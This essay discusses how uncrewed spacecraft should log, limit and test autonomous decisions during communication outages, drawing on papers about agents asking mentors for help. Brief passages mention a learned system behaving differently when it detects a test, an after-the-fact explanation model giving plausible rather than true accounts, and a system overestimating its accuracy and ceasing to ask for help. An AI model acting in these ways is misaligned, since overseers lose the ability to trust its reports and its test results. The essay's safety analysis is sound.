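The machine should first report what it did. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders*, a 2026 article about military space systems, asks for three records of each automated decision:

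- what the system observed, and how confident it was;
- which options it had, and how it scored them;
- which version of the model was running.

The first lets a reviewer tell a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad information. The article also warns against having a second model write the explanation afterwards, because this gives a plausible account rather than a true one. For the same reason, separate software should record the commands that reached the equipment.

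A full record may take a long time to send. If a ship made 210 decisions during a three-week conjunction and kept one megabyte of data for each, sending the data would take at least 14.5 hours over a rover's direct link to Earth, or about five minutes through the main Mars relay orbiter. On a slow link, the ship should first send a short list of every change, and engineers can then request the data behind any that surprise them.

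Next, engineers compare the list with the state they expected and with independent readings. If the list shows the ship running on pump B but pump A is drawing power, they have to resolve the difference before changing anything in the cooling system.

They also have to cancel commands that no longer fit. The Bundle Protocol, an internet standard for networks with long interruptions, stores messages until it can deliver them and discards them after an expiry time. Eurasia Review points out that a command can arrive before it expires and still be wrong for the spacecraft's present state. A version number could reveal the mismatch. Suppose engineers write a command for configuration 41, but the spacecraft changes two settings during the outage and is now in configuration 43. It then holds the command and requests confirmation.

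Refusing a command from Earth is also a form of authority. Hogan recommends that a spacecraft's fault-protection designers and its operators agree early about when it may refuse. For example, they might require an emergency command to work in any configuration. Once Earth and the spacecraft agree on the spacecraft's state, people can renew the permissions that lapsed, but the spacecraft must still be able to respond to urgent faults in the meantime.

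### What is proved about asking for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines mathematically whether a learning system, or agent, can avoid irreversible mistakes by asking a human mentor. The agent faces a long series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks the mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and multiplying these chances gives the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

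The first result is that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into so many groups that the agent cannot ask about them all. An answer about one group gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, and over enough decisions the chance of a catastrophe approaches certainty.

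The second result is positive and needs stronger assumptions. The most important is local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

*loss of safety from reusing an earlier answer ≤ L × distance between the two situations*

where *L* is a constant. The agent must also know a set of possible mentor policies that is simple enough to learn. One way to meet this condition is a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the set contains every possible combination of answers. In that case, the situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places.

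The agent learns a policy from the mentor's answers. Before it acts, it finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose the action it plans to take. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. As the number of decisions grows, the agent's overall chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions on which it asks approaches zero. Because the guarantee is relative to the mentor, an agent with a reckless mentor will be about as reckless.

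*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents whose actions permanently change the situations they face next, and which must do useful work as well as survive. An agent that wrecks its rover on the first day is counted as having failed, even if it acts sensibly afterward. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had proved a related result, but only for a finite number of possible environments and situations.

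The number of questions can still be huge. With constant factors left out, the 2025 bound for a million decisions is about 32,000 questions if one number describes each situation, and over 530,000 if ten numbers do. A spacecraft has thousands of sensor readings. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

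The biggest difficulty for a remote site is that both papers assume the mentor answers before the agent has to act. If the agent can wait safely, a delay mostly just slows it down. Otherwise, it has to guess in the situations where the proof relies on the mentor, and the guarantee no longer applies. If a tenth of the 210 decisions in the conjunction example were unfamiliar, the ship would need the mentor's help 21 times and get no answer. A good safe mode may give the agent time to ask, which is another reason to design one.

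Other work includes delay but leaves out catastrophe. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that late feedback adds a fixed amount to a learner's total losses when situations arise at random. When an opponent chooses them, it multiplies the losses. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that can pass questions to experts with a queue. The best policy is to ask whenever:

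*chance that the model is right < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)*

With a penalty of 100 for an error, the model should ask when its accuracy is below 95% if asking carries a penalty of 5, but only below 80% if a long queue raises that penalty to 20. The algorithm starts with a low estimate of the model's accuracy because it receives the right answer only when it asks. A system that overestimated its accuracy would stop asking and never discover its mistake. But this analysis gives every error the same penalty and includes no errors that end the mission.

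Late corrections can also teach a system the wrong lesson. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) found that a program in simulated driving learned less from an expert who took over late. For example, if someone grabs the controls just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. A modified method reduced crashes by using a record of how late each intervention came. A remote team could keep the same record for corrections it sends after an outage.

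### Whether to fix authority before launch

In 2026, The Space Review published two articles arguing that people should decide during design what military spacecraft may do on their own. *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* describes an early-warning satellite with seconds to dodge an approaching spacecraft. Nobody could approve the manoeuvre in time, so the article argues that the limits, and responsibility for mistakes, should be settled in advance and built into the hardware and software. It predicts that attempts to add them to billion-dollar systems later will fail. *Decisions without deciders* makes a similar argument about cost and adds that electricity and telecommunications companies already have binding priority rules for emergencies, written in calm conditions.

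The satellite example is weaker than it looks because people and their chain of command cause nearly all the delay. A signal takes only about a quarter of a second to reach that orbit and return, which is not the "massive light-time delay" the article describes. A faster approval process might remove some of the delay. The argument is much stronger for Mars, or for any craft whose link an enemy is jamming.

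Controllers can set some limits after launch. The Perseverance rover received new positioning software years after landing, and controllers could change its permissions in the same way. But a physical lock, an independent clock or a separate computer for the monitor has to be on board at launch. Most other limits need only be in place before each loss of contact, so controllers can base them on what they have learned since launch.

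The main objection is that rules written in advance fail when something happens that nobody foresaw. The Hitomi satellite followed its rules until it broke apart. Eurasia Review warns that a system can obey its rules perfectly when the rules are wrong for the flight. Tight limits can also waste a mission, and Eurasia Review gives the example of a brief geological event that ends before Earth can permit the system to observe it.

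Supporters can reply that people can forbid certain outcomes, such as letting the pipes freeze, without prescribing a response to each fault. The machine is then free to choose how to avoid those outcomes. People can also authorise a class of opportunities in advance, such as any observation that uses less than 2% of the battery. *Decisions without deciders* cites published software that reasons about legal constraints and returns a set of permitted options instead of a single answer. If no permitted option looks good, the machine can enter its safe state.

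This reply works well when a safe state exists. When none exists, the forbidden action may be the only one that would help. A rule against using the last spare pump could lead to the loss of a ship that the pump would have saved, and an uncrewed ship has no one aboard to override the rule.

Removing the rule would not solve the problem, because someone would still have chosen to let the software decide. Its decisions are also least tested in unforeseen situations. Owners have to compare the two errors for each action. A strict ban makes sense for firing a weapon, where a wrong action could start a war. For the spare pump, a ban with an exception for otherwise fatal faults is probably better, even though the software might apply the exception wrongly.

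### Testing limits before a long silence

Engineers can test many limits individually. To test a monitor, they can place a simulated habitat just inside its temperature limit, have the learned program give the worst possible commands, and check whether the backup keeps the pipes from freezing. To test a timer, they can move the clock forward. Eurasia Review suggests sending a simulated Mars craft an outdated command, restoring only some of its sensors, and giving it a chance to make an observation that will pass before Earth can reply. For re-entry, it suggests simulating a longer blackout than planned, with conflicting instrument readings. Testers should count missed opportunities as well as damage, because otherwise the most cautious system will get the best score.

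Testing everything together for the length of an outage is much harder. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 three-week outages end in failure, engineers would need about 300 successful trials, which would take 17 years on a single test rig. Moving the clock forward saves time but can hide problems that build up slowly, such as memory filling with logs, a drifting sensor or a valve that sticks after days without moving.

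Many simulations can run in parallel, but they contain only the faults that someone has put in. A full-size copy of the ship on Earth would have real valves and wiring, but it would be in Earth's gravity and have technicians nearby. The technicians would probably step in before the system destroyed expensive equipment, which would cut short the most informative failures. A learned system might also behave differently if it detected that the outage was a test. Badger and colleagues list better ways to verify autonomous systems among the technologies that an empty Mars ship needs most.

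Operators can also practise on the real machine while the link still works. They could leave a ship alone for a day on the way to Mars, then for a week, watching its telemetry but sending nothing unless it was in danger. The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements in this way, as a system proves reliable. An uneventful week would show that the timers, permissions and records work together, but it would be weak evidence of how the ship would handle rare faults. At the urgent-fault rate of 1.7 a year recorded on the space station, a week has only about a 3% chance of including one, so operators would have to create faults deliberately on a ship they must not damage.
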